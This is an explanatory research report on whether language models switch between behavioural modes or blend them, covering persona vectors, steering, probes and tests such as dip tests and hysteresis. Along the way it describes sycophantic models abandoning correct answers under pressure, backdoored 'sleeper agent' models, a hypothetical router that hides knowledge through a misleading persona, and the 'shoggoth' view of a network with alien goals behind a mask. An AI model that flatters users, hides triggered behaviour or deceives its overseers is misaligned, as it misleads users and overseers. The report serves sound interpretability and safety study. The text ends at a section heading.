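# Do language models switch between behavioural modes or blend them?

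## Behavioural modes and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. The same network can act as a helpful assistant, refuse a request, flatter the user, speak as a fictional villain, or carry out a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it. A behavioural mode is a cluster of behaviours that tend to appear together, such as the apologies and offers of safer help that usually come with a refusal. Under this definition, a mode may or may not have a sharp boundary.

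A language model's behaviour can appear to change gradually or abruptly. One chatbot might become slightly more flattering with each turn of a long conversation, first praising the user's questions, then granting that the user's mistakes have some merit, and finally repeating a mistake as fact. Another might write sound code until a particular string of characters appears in the prompt, and then write code with security holes. The question is whether language models switch between separate states or have graded tendencies that overlap and combine.

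The flattering chatbot shows sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or prefers at the expense of the truth. The chatbot with the secret string has a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a cue, called the trigger, and that does not appear without it. Researchers who build such models on purpose call them sleeper agents. A refusal is a response that declines the user's request. A persona is a character that a model can enact, with traits, aims and a manner of speech. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any consistent set of tendencies across responses, including a plain habit of agreeing with the user.

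Even sycophancy is a less clear case of gradual change than it looks. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. A judge model scored each reply from 4 (holding firmly to the correct position) to 0 (asserting the falsehood outright). On questions with a false premise, between 25% and 51% of conversations had reached 0 by turn 5, depending on which of four commercial models was tested, and between 65% and 97% had done so by turn 25. (A few of those conversations started from a wrong answer.) The share rises steadily, but it is measured across a hundred conversations per model, and sudden changes at different turns can produce a steady rise. In one conversation, about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro still held firmly to its position at turn 9 but had abandoned it by turn 12.

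### From prompt to response

Whether a change in a model's behaviour counts as sudden depends on which step in producing a response is measured.

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its own result to the running list, which engineers call the residual stream. After the last layer the network turns the activations of the final token into one score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

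p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Software around the network then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this loop autoregressive sampling. A response of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws.

A small enough change in a model's activations changes its token probabilities only a little, but sampling then selects a single token. Suppose that after some borderline request the model gives "Sure" a probability of 70% as its first word and "Sorry" 30%, and that a slight rewording of the request makes it 60% and 40%. Any one response still starts with one word or the other, and each later token depends on that start. A hundred responses to the reworded request might contain sixty that help and forty that refuse, and perhaps none that does a bit of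 both. Flattery is different, since a single paragraph can correct a mistake and excessively praise the person who made it. A jump may therefore occur in the activations, in the probabilities or only in the sampled text, and finding it in one of these places does not establish it in the others.

### Directions, steering and probes

Anyone can read the sampled text and, with enough samples, estimate the probabilities. The activations are harder to interpret because they are lists of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers usually look for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which some trait varies.

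Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a typical recipe. They note that the field has no precise definition of a persona and settle for a working one, a disposition that a written description and a scoring rubric can capture; their four examples are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait they write prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it, and let the model respond to both. A judge model scores every response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers throw out those that score too low. They then average the activations at one layer over the remaining responses in each group and subtract:

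**v** = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

The result **v** is the direction, or persona vector. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the sycophantic responses averaged (4, 5) and the honest ones (1, 1), then **v** would be (3, 4), which has length 5. The projection **h**·**v** / ‖**v**‖ measures how far a new activation **h** lies along this direction. For **h** = (2, 3), it is (2×3 + 3×4)/5 = 3.6. The honest average projects to 1.4 and the sycophantic average to 6.4, so the new response lies a little under halfway between them.

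Steering changes behaviour by adding a multiple of the same direction to the activations during generation. Adding two units along **v** moves (2, 3) to (3.2, 4.6), which has a projection of 5.6. If **v** represents sycophancy well, this makes the response more sycophantic, and subtracting makes it less so. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the added vector to the typical size of the model's activations at that layer, so that a given setting is roughly comparable across models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring as another use of persona vectors, along with removing traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

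These tools can be misleading about whether models switch between modes or blend them. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction whether the responses form two separate clusters or a continuous spread. The method also discards weakly expressive responses, which is sensible for finding a direction but removes the data needed to tell whether any responses fall in between. Researchers can use steering to strengthen a trait gradually, which shows that intermediate activations produce intermediate behaviour, but the model may never reach those activations without steering.

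More than one direction can steer a model toward the same behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Those early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), but they still steered the finished chat model. A projection therefore measures behaviour along just one of many possible directions.

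A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. The most common kind learns a weight for each number in the list, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the text expresses fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work equally well on models before and after chat training, which suggests that the emotional information was already present after pretraining. A good probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering. A probe may also fail under conditions that differ from those it was trained on. To address this, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests fifteen candidate personas on 500 tasks each and selects a set whose preferences vary widely. If the personas were nearly identical,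 success would show only that the probe works within a single mode.

### The model as a simulator of characters

The idea that language models have separate behavioural modes owes much to an argument about what predicting text involves. Early writers on AI risk had mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders or oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that language models are instead simulators, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. On this view, a network that has learned to continue every sort of document can continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's, and the characters it simulates, called simulacra, exist only while the network runs.

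Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea through a comparison with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object without naming it does not settle on one. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. They argue that characters work the same way. The chatbot maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on. Their claim is about the chatbot's outputs, and they take no stance on whether the network represents any such characters internally.

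Base models, which have had no training beyond prediction, fit this picture well. Commercial chatbots have also gone through post-training, in which developers reward good answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and they mostly stay in the Assistant role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, extends the picture to these chatbots. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training then works like evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Hypotheses that predict the rewarded answers gain weight relative to the others. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts this privileged Assistant persona with the older view, which had only fleeting personas.

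In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues discuss but find somewhat too strong, this is Bayes' rule:

odds after training = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a made-up case, the odds before training that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning are 1 to 49, and a malicious programmer is fifty times as likely as a well-meaning one to add a security hole to code unasked. A single training example of this behaviour then raises the odds to 50 to 49, though real fine-tuning moves in far smaller steps. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would barely move. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful, and why the effect goes away when the training prompts request the insecure code.

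The account is easy to fit to results after the fact. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, a defender could have replied that most insecure code comes from careless people rather than malicious ones. The evidence from activations is harder to reinterpret in this way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from early pretraining still steer the finished chat model, which is expected if post-training selects among characters already there but surprising if it builds the Assistant from nothing.

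Does selection among personas imply switching? Not by itself. *R²A* (2026) writes the idea as a formula:

π(τ | *x*, *p*) = ∫ *q*(*z* | *x*, *p*) P(τ | *x*, *z*) d*z*

Here *x* is the context, *p* a description of the desired persona, *z* the persona the model ends up with and τ the resulting behaviour. The term *q* gives the probability of selecting each persona, and P gives the behaviour that follows from it. If *z* can only be one of a few distinct characters, the formula describes a mixture, in which each response comes from one mode. But *z* can equally vary along a continuum that includes, for example, a half-sycophantic Assistant, and then a single response can blend tendencies.

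### Router, operating system and shoggoth

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour its personas explain, and they describe a range of views on what else might explain it. Each view has consequences for switching, though none was proposed as a theory of it.

On the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine, the Assistant is a person inside the simulation it runs, and all goals belong to the simulated characters. Behaviour should then change as the evidence in the context changes, gradually if the evidence accumulates slowly and quickly if a prompt contains overwhelming evidence for another character. The looser version of this view allows for post-training to add small mechanisms such as a content filter, which could change behaviour abruptly without a change of character.

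The shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at the other extreme. It holds that the network itself has goals, possibly quite alien ones, and uses the Assistant as a mask. In an unusual enough situation, the network could drop the mask and stop acting as any persona. This would be the most drastic kind of switch, and a long record of good behaviour by the Assistant would do little to rule it out.

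The router view is in between, and is the closest to a theory of switching. It holds that post-training may produce a simple mechanism that picks which persona to enact. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch between several personas when the estimate gets high. No persona needs to have engagement as its goal. The behaviour at every moment is that of some ordinary character ("locally persona-like", in the authors' phrase), so the only sign of the router is the pattern of switches.

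Their second example of a router matters more for safety. In it, a model has learned two characters: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might speak as Bob when the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise, which would mislead the user even though neither character lies. A probe that learned to detect lying characters could well miss the second case.

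The limited evidence counts mainly against the extremes. Given the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were a line in a data file, much as a base model would. A shoggoth with steady goals of its own should show them there too. To test the opposite extreme, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads would assign the model a harmless probability problem, and tails would assign it a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two about equal odds. A pure predictor should not favour heads, so some of the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues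 call themselves "genuinely uncertain" which view is right. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that the answer may change as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Gemma-3-4B, a small model, contains what looks like part of a router. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compares the model as its default Assistant, in four assigned roles and as a storyteller. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active in 7.7% of the Assistant samples, in 91% to 100% of the samples for each role and in every story that a user had asked for. When active, its strength was similar across settings. Suppressing it together with a related feature made the model sound like an assistant attempting a character instead of the character itself.

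But the roles overlapped with the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four roles, including the factory robot, so a role seems to keep much of the Assistant and add to it. In emotional conversations, Gemma entered the immersed mode at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues describe this mode as "potentially graded". Some of the sharpness between modes may come from the type of autoencoder used, which sets any activity below a threshold to zero.

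## How a switch differs from a blend, and how to test for each

The findings on Gemma's roles fit either a switch or a blend, because a role adds a feature of its own but keeps much of the Assistant. To tell which it is, we need definitions of a switch and a blend that predict different text.

Let *x* be the context, *y* a response, and *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) the distribution of responses that mode *k* would give by itself. In a switch, the context selects one mode *k*, and the response follows that mode alone:

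p(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

In a mixture, the context only sets a weight *w*ₖ for each mode, and the weights add up to 1:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

Each response still comes from one mode, but the weights can change smoothly with the context. When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture behaves like a switch.

In a blend, the network adds up several tendencies before the software samples anything. If *z*ₖ stands for the token scores that tendency *k* would produce alone, then

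p(next token | *x*) = softmax( Σₖ *a*ₖ(*x*) *z*ₖ(*x*) )

The addition can also happen earlier, in the activations, as **h** = **h**₀ + Σₖ *a*ₖ**v**ₖ, where **v**ₖ is the direction for tendency *k*. Steering changes one of the weights *a*ₖ by hand.

Adding scores in a blend differs from averaging probabilities in a mixture, because the softmax turns sums of scores into products. If politeness makes an insult almost impossible, the insult stays rare in a blend of politeness and abuse, but in a mixture it can appear whenever the response comes from the abusive mode.

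### A worked example

Suppose a model has a mode A, in which each sentence is hostile with probability 0.02, and a mode B, in which the probability is 0.98. B has weight 0.3. The average share of hostile sentences is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.308. Now take a blend in which every sentence has a 30.8% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. Anyone who reads only one sentence per answer will never tell the two models apart, however many answers they read. Answers of three sentences are enough to separate them:

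| Hostile sentences in the answer | Mixture | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 33.1% |
| One | 4.1% | 44.2% |
| Two | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Three | 28.2% | 2.9% |

The bottom row is calculated as 0.3 × 0.98³ + 0.7 × 0.02³ for the mixture and 0.308³ for the blend. Almost two thirds of the blend's answers contain both kinds of sentence, compared with 6% of the mixture's.

The middle rows are more useful for distinguishing a switch from a blend, because a blend can also produce many thoroughly hostile answers if its strength varies from one answer to the next. If each answer had its own chance of hostility, and those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the four counts would occur in 25% of answers. Sentences in the same answer would then tend to match, even though there were no separate modes. An absence of answers in the middle rows is evidence for separate modes.

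The weights also mean something different in a blend. The log odds of a hostile sentence are −3.9 in A and +3.9 in B. Adding them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives −1.6, or a probability of 17%. B would need a weight of about 0.4 to reach 30.8%.

### Commitment through sampled text

A network that only predicts the next piece of text can produce a mixture by using what it has already written as evidence of which mode the text is in. It doesn't need to select a mode at the start and store that choice.

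In the example, the odds of B against A start at 3 to 7. A hostile sentence is 49 times as likely under B, so after one such sentence the odds are 21 to 1 and the weight of B rises from 0.3 to about 0.95. After a harmless first sentence, the odds are 3 to 343 and the weight falls to about 0.01. The chance that the second sentence is hostile is therefore 94% after a hostile first sentence and 3% after a harmless one. Multiplying the chances of a hostile sentence at each of the three steps gives 0.308 × 0.936 × 0.979 = 0.282, the same figure as in the table. No step required a hidden choice of mode, since the first sentence was partly chance and the later ones followed from it.

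In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a source of error. In their example, a prize is in one of two boxes, and a model learns from an expert who knows which. The model, which does not know, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, because the expert's choices were always right. They call this a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about where the prize is, so the predicted probability stays at one half.

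Applying the same remedy to the hostile sentences would hold the weight of B at 0.3 throughout. Every sentence would then have a 30.8% chance of being hostile, and the mixture would become the blend in the right-hand column. The two columns therefore differ only in whether the model learns from its own text. Unlike a prize, a character may have no facts outside the text for the model to get wrong. The chatbot that Shanahan and colleagues describe playing twenty questions is an example.

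The average weight stays the same. After the first sentence it is 0.308 × 0.955 + 0.692 × 0.009, which is still 0.3, although the weight in each individual answer is now close to 0 or 1. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and every consistent Bayesian predictor has it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models for this property and found that they satisfied it on short sampled sequences but departed from it on longer ones. The derivation is therefore a better guide to the opening of a response than to a long conversation. Models can also commit late. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found single tokens partway through a response that changed its eventual answer.

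How quickly text commits a model to one mode depends on how different the modes are. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) note that any language model can be described as a mixture, for example by splitting its distribution according to the sources of its training data. Calling a model a mixture is therefore informative only if the components are distinguishable. Their criterion is that text from one component must keep favouring it over the other, by at least a fixed average amount per sentence on a log scale. In the hostile example, a sentence written in mode B favours B by 3.7 on average. Modes that were hostile 30% and 32% of the time would be separate in theory but hard to tell apart in practice, because the average would be about 0.001 and it would take some four thousand sentences to supply the same evidence.

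### Four levels

A language model can switch between modes at one of four levels and blend them at another. In the activations, different responses may form clusters with little between them or one continuous cloud. In the output probabilities, the weight of a mode may or may not jump when the context changes slightly. A single response may stay in one mode, change course or show several tendencies together. During training, a behaviour may appear suddenly or gradually as model size or the number of training examples increases.

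In the hostile model, the weight of B can change gradually while nearly every answer stays wholly hostile or wholly harmless. Its activations could show either a switch or a blend. The network might represent the probability of B on a graded scale, and sampling would then determine whether each answer is hostile or harmless.

### Tests and what each can show

The most direct test for a mixture is to score many responses to one prompt and look for two peaks. Hartigan's dip test does this formally by measuring how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The responses should all come from the same prompt, because pooling easy and provocative prompts can create two peaks in a model that only blends. A single peak does not rule out a mixture, since two equally common modes with bell-shaped scores produce two peaks only if their averages are more than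 two standard deviations apart. Because early sentences shape later ones, two peaks in finished responses do not show that the network already had two states before the first token.

Another test raises the dose of an intervention, such as the strength of steering or the number of examples in the prompt, and looks for a threshold. The difficulty is that a steady internal change can look like one. With two modes, the weight of B is the sigmoid of its log odds *L*:

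*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a concept lies along a straight direction in the activations, steering by an amount *m* adds a constant multiple of *m* to the log odds, *L*. Increasing *L* from −6 to −4 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which few people would notice, but increasing it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Plotting *L* against *m* removes this effect. If the plot is a straight line, the apparent threshold came from the sigmoid that converts log odds to probability. If the plot still shows a jump, the jump needs another explanation.

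Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a similar result for a simplified network and check it on eleven language models. As steering gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens instead rise and then fall. In their simplified network, steering with strength α changes the probability of token *z* according to

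p_α(*z*) ∝ p₀(*z*) exp(α *M*(*z*))

where *M*(*z*) says how much more likely the token is, on a log scale, in contexts that express the concept. A token gains probability as long as its *M* is above the current average, and loses it once stronger tokens have pulled the average past it.

This matters for a further test, which looks for intermediate behaviour at intermediate doses. For example, a hypothetical model might give friendly replies (*M* = 0) 90% of the time, curt replies (*M* = 1) 9% of the time and hostile replies (*M* = 2) 1% of the time. As α rises, the curt share climbs to 32% and then shrinks as hostile replies take over. If curt replies had started at 0.01%, they would never have passed 0.05%, and the model would have appeared to flip from friendly to hostile. The internal push is equally smooth in both cases, but in the second the model had almost no intermediate replies available.

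An average halfway between two modes is no evidence of intermediate behaviour, because half the responses may come from each. The test has to look at single responses, and it should exclude incoherent ones, since strong steering degrades the text and a judge may give a garbled answer a middling score. (The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues cannot settle whether one response combines tendencies, because it assumes that each context contains only one concept.)

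The shape of the curve also depends on the steering direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for deception at seven steering strengths. Steering along the difference between the average activations had a measured effect of 0.30 at strength 1 and 1.53 at strength 2, which could look like a threshold. Steering along a direction taken from a trained probe had a positive effect at both strength −2 (+0.37) and strength +2 (+0.13). A threshold found along one direction may therefore reflect that direction more than the behaviour.

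Hysteresis is harder to produce by accident. The experimenter raises the dose until the behaviour changes, then lowers it and checks whether the behaviour changes back at the same point. If the model has two stable states, it should stay in the new one for a while as the dose falls. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between the outward and return paths, in agents with an added emotional state. The area was zero without carry-over between steps, 4.36 with simple carry-over and 21.19 with the most inertia.

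But none of those agents needed two separate states to show hysteresis. A quantity that responds slowly will lag in both directions as the dose changes. Waiting longer at each dose should shrink that lag, but the gap would remain if there were two stable states.

A language model's behaviour can also persist because of the text already in its context. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) steered single neurons to change a model's output, then stopped steering. One behaviour largely went away, but a change of language persisted. To test whether the text could explain this, the experimenters gave the unsteered model an opening in the new language. It continued in that language for 11 of 12 prompts, but never did so from an ordinary opening. The text was therefore enough to explain the persistence, without a lasting change in the neuron. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026)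 similarly warns that claims about stable "basins" of behaviour are fragile when each step depends on earlier text and sampling.

Researchers can also test for hysteresis during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, 40 safe examples largely reversed this, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this apparent hysteresis disappeared once the experimenters matched the lengths.

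The remaining test combines two interventions to see whether their effects add up, again measured in log odds. Suppose *L* starts at −3, a probability of 5%, and steering and a set of examples each add 2. Either one alone raises the probability to 27%, but together they raise it to 73%. On the probability scale this looks like an interaction, although the two effects have only been added in log odds. If effects add in log odds, both interventions probably act on the same graded quantity, and there is less reason to suppose that there is a gate only the combination can open. Both a mixture and a blend can show additive effects, so this test does not distinguish between them.

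*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* offered a model pairs of tasks and steered it towards one of them. With two harmless tasks, the probability of choosing the steered task levelled off at about 0.5 for the Assistant but went above 0.7 for an evil persona. If the effects of persona and steering were purely additive, enough steering would bring both probabilities close to 1. The effect of this steering direction therefore depends on which persona is active, and a single sum of separate contributions does not describe the model. Steering towards one task and away from the other brought every persona to nearly 1, where any differences between personas would not show.

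### Separability and thresholded scores

A probe can separate two behaviours perfectly even if they are not distinct states, though researchers sometimes take perfect separation as a sign that they are. A flat boundary in *d* dimensions can divide any *d* + 1 points in general position in every possible way. With 1,000 responses and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe could therefore perfectly separate labels assigned by coin flip. Testing on new responses catches this, but a probe can pass that test even when there is no gap between the behaviours. For example, a probe could learn to tell warm days from cool ones with a cut-off at 15 degrees, although temperature is continuous. Bigelow and colleagues describe a linear probe as measuring the extent to which a concept is present. Whether there is a gap depends on how the projections of unselected responses are distributed, and accuracy does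 not measure this.

Scores can create jumps too. The best-known case concerns abilities such as arithmetic, which several groups in 2022 described as "emergent" because they seemed to appear abruptly once models were large enough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring was often responsible. If an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently, then

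accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability *p*, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 takes its accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of claimed emergent abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. It also found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens.

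Cut-offs are just as common in studies of behavioural modes. Rao and colleagues count a response as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If every response fell from 35 to 25 on alignment, the misalignment rate could go from 0% to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming a jump, including using a continuous score, varying the prompts, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that move before the visible change.

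Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover every case. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that the number of wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer and by squared error, and performance still rose sharply once the models' pretraining loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. But Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis of more than 5,000 models by Sun and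 Wang that found only gradual trends on twelve benchmarks.

The most useful reply for the question of modes is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which trained hundreds of small models on tasks such as addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than those in training and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A study that trained only one model per size, as most do, could have found a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds.

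The two groups remained under a continuous score. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the top of a small Qwen model with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The dip test rejected a single peak for the loss on those questions (p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss had only one peak. In some conditions, groups appeared in the continuous score that were not visible in accuracy.

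A grammar experiment in the same study produced both patterns. The training data fit two rules for forming questions, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Testing the models on new sentences showed which rule they had learned. Models with three layers clustered around 70% correct, applying neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, which means they followed the structural rule, and some scored 0%, which means they followed the word-order rule.

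## Personas induced by examples and by steering

The small models in the grammar experiment learned their rule during training. A chat model can also take on a persona after training, when its prompt contains examples of the persona's answers or when someone steers its activations. In their work on belief dynamics, Bigelow and colleagues combined both methods to look for thresholds and to test whether the two effects add up in log odds.

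Each of their questions is "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. There are 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest, so a model that merely became more likely to answer "Yes" would not score higher. The prompt contains up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The experimenters read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the model's token scores, so they did not need to sample text.

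The experiments used traits that chat models rarely show, so that each persona would start with a low probability and have room to rise. The main experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 along a difference between average activations, and were repeated on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The results for each combination of steering strength and number of examples are averages over 100 random sequences of examples.

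### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as the persona or that it should not. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + log likelihood ratio

The first term on the right is a constant, *b*, which is negative for a trait that the model rarely shows. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, *N* examples would contribute an amount proportional to *N*. Earlier experiments had found that later examples add less, following a power law, so the formula multiplies the evidence by *N*^(−α), which leaves γ*N*^(1−α). Steering by an amount *m* adds *a*·*m*, as the straight-line result in the previous section implies. Together these give

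*L* = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

and the probability of the persona's answer is the sigmoid of *L*. In this account, steering changes how plausible the persona is before the model has seen any examples, and the examples then count as evidence for it. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when *L* passes zero, which happens at

*N** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

As an illustration with invented values, let *b* = −6, γ = 1, 1 − α = 0.5 and *a* = 2:

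| Examples | *L*, no steering | Probability | *L*, *m* = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The crossover comes at 36 examples without steering and at 16 with it. *L* rises by 2 with each row, and the number of examples needed for each rise grows from 4 at the first step to 28 at the last. Steering adds another 2 to *L* in every row, regardless of the number of examples.

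On a grid of steering strengths and numbers of examples, Bigelow and colleagues find two "phases", one in which the persona's answers dominate and one in which the default answers do. Their formula has no jump between the phases. In the terms of this report, it describes a mixture whose weight varies smoothly. The boundary is where *L* passes zero and the sigmoid is steepest, and a logarithmic axis makes it look sharper. In the illustration, the climb from 12% to 88% takes two of the seven doublings of *N* between 1 example and 128. Their warning that behaviour may change dramatically after a small change in the prompt is still correct for anyone who sees only the answers. The task could not have revealed a blend, since every answer is yes or no.

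### How well the formula fits

The formula has four constants to fit to 725 averages for each persona and model. Bigelow and colleagues withheld the data for a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted them from the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at *r* = 0.98, and the predicted crossover points with the observed ones at *r* = 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 on Qwen, and both were 0.97 on Gemma. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98, though it often needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that chat models show readily, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the examples taught the model to rotate the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

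A high correlation is easy to achieve here because many of the averages are close to 0 or 1, so any curve that rises in roughly the right place will match them. The formula also predicts the crossover points, which is a harder test, although most of the withheld strengths lay between strengths used in the fit.

A bigger problem is that the formula was fitted to averages. Sudden jumps at different points in different sequences could average out to a smooth curve, as with the sycophantic conversations described earlier. The good fit therefore does not show whether the probability changes smoothly within any one sequence of examples. The same experiments produced probabilities for individual prompts, which could settle this.

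The formula also works only within limits. Llama responded as predicted to steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards 50/50, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. The formula only compares a persona with its absence, so it does not cover three or more competing characters.

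Another result fits poorly with the idea that each persona has one fixed direction. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the steering direction from prompts that already contained examples. A single example turned the direction sharply away from the original, and the new directions had a weaker effect than the original at the same vector length.

Steering may change something like a belief about which persona to enact, or it may only push particular words. The even split between "Yes" and "No" counts against a simple push towards one word, but *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The experimenters steered two models with vectors meant to represent simple word tasks, then changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with the labels.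 In one of the two models, vectors for other tasks worked at least as well as the right one. The experimenters also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at later layers, and found no sign that the first push had quickly set off a self-sustaining task state.

Bigelow and colleagues also did not test for hysteresis, since all their examples agreed with the persona. The general form of their likelihood depends on the numbers of examples for and against the persona, so adding an equal number of contrary examples should bring *L* back to *b*. Work on other behaviours suggests that the return may be incomplete. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), models that had been pressured to accept a wrong answer still chose its text 55% and 60% of the time on two benchmarks after the options were relettered. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that carry-over from earlier turns was strongest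 for refusal.

### One direction under several personas

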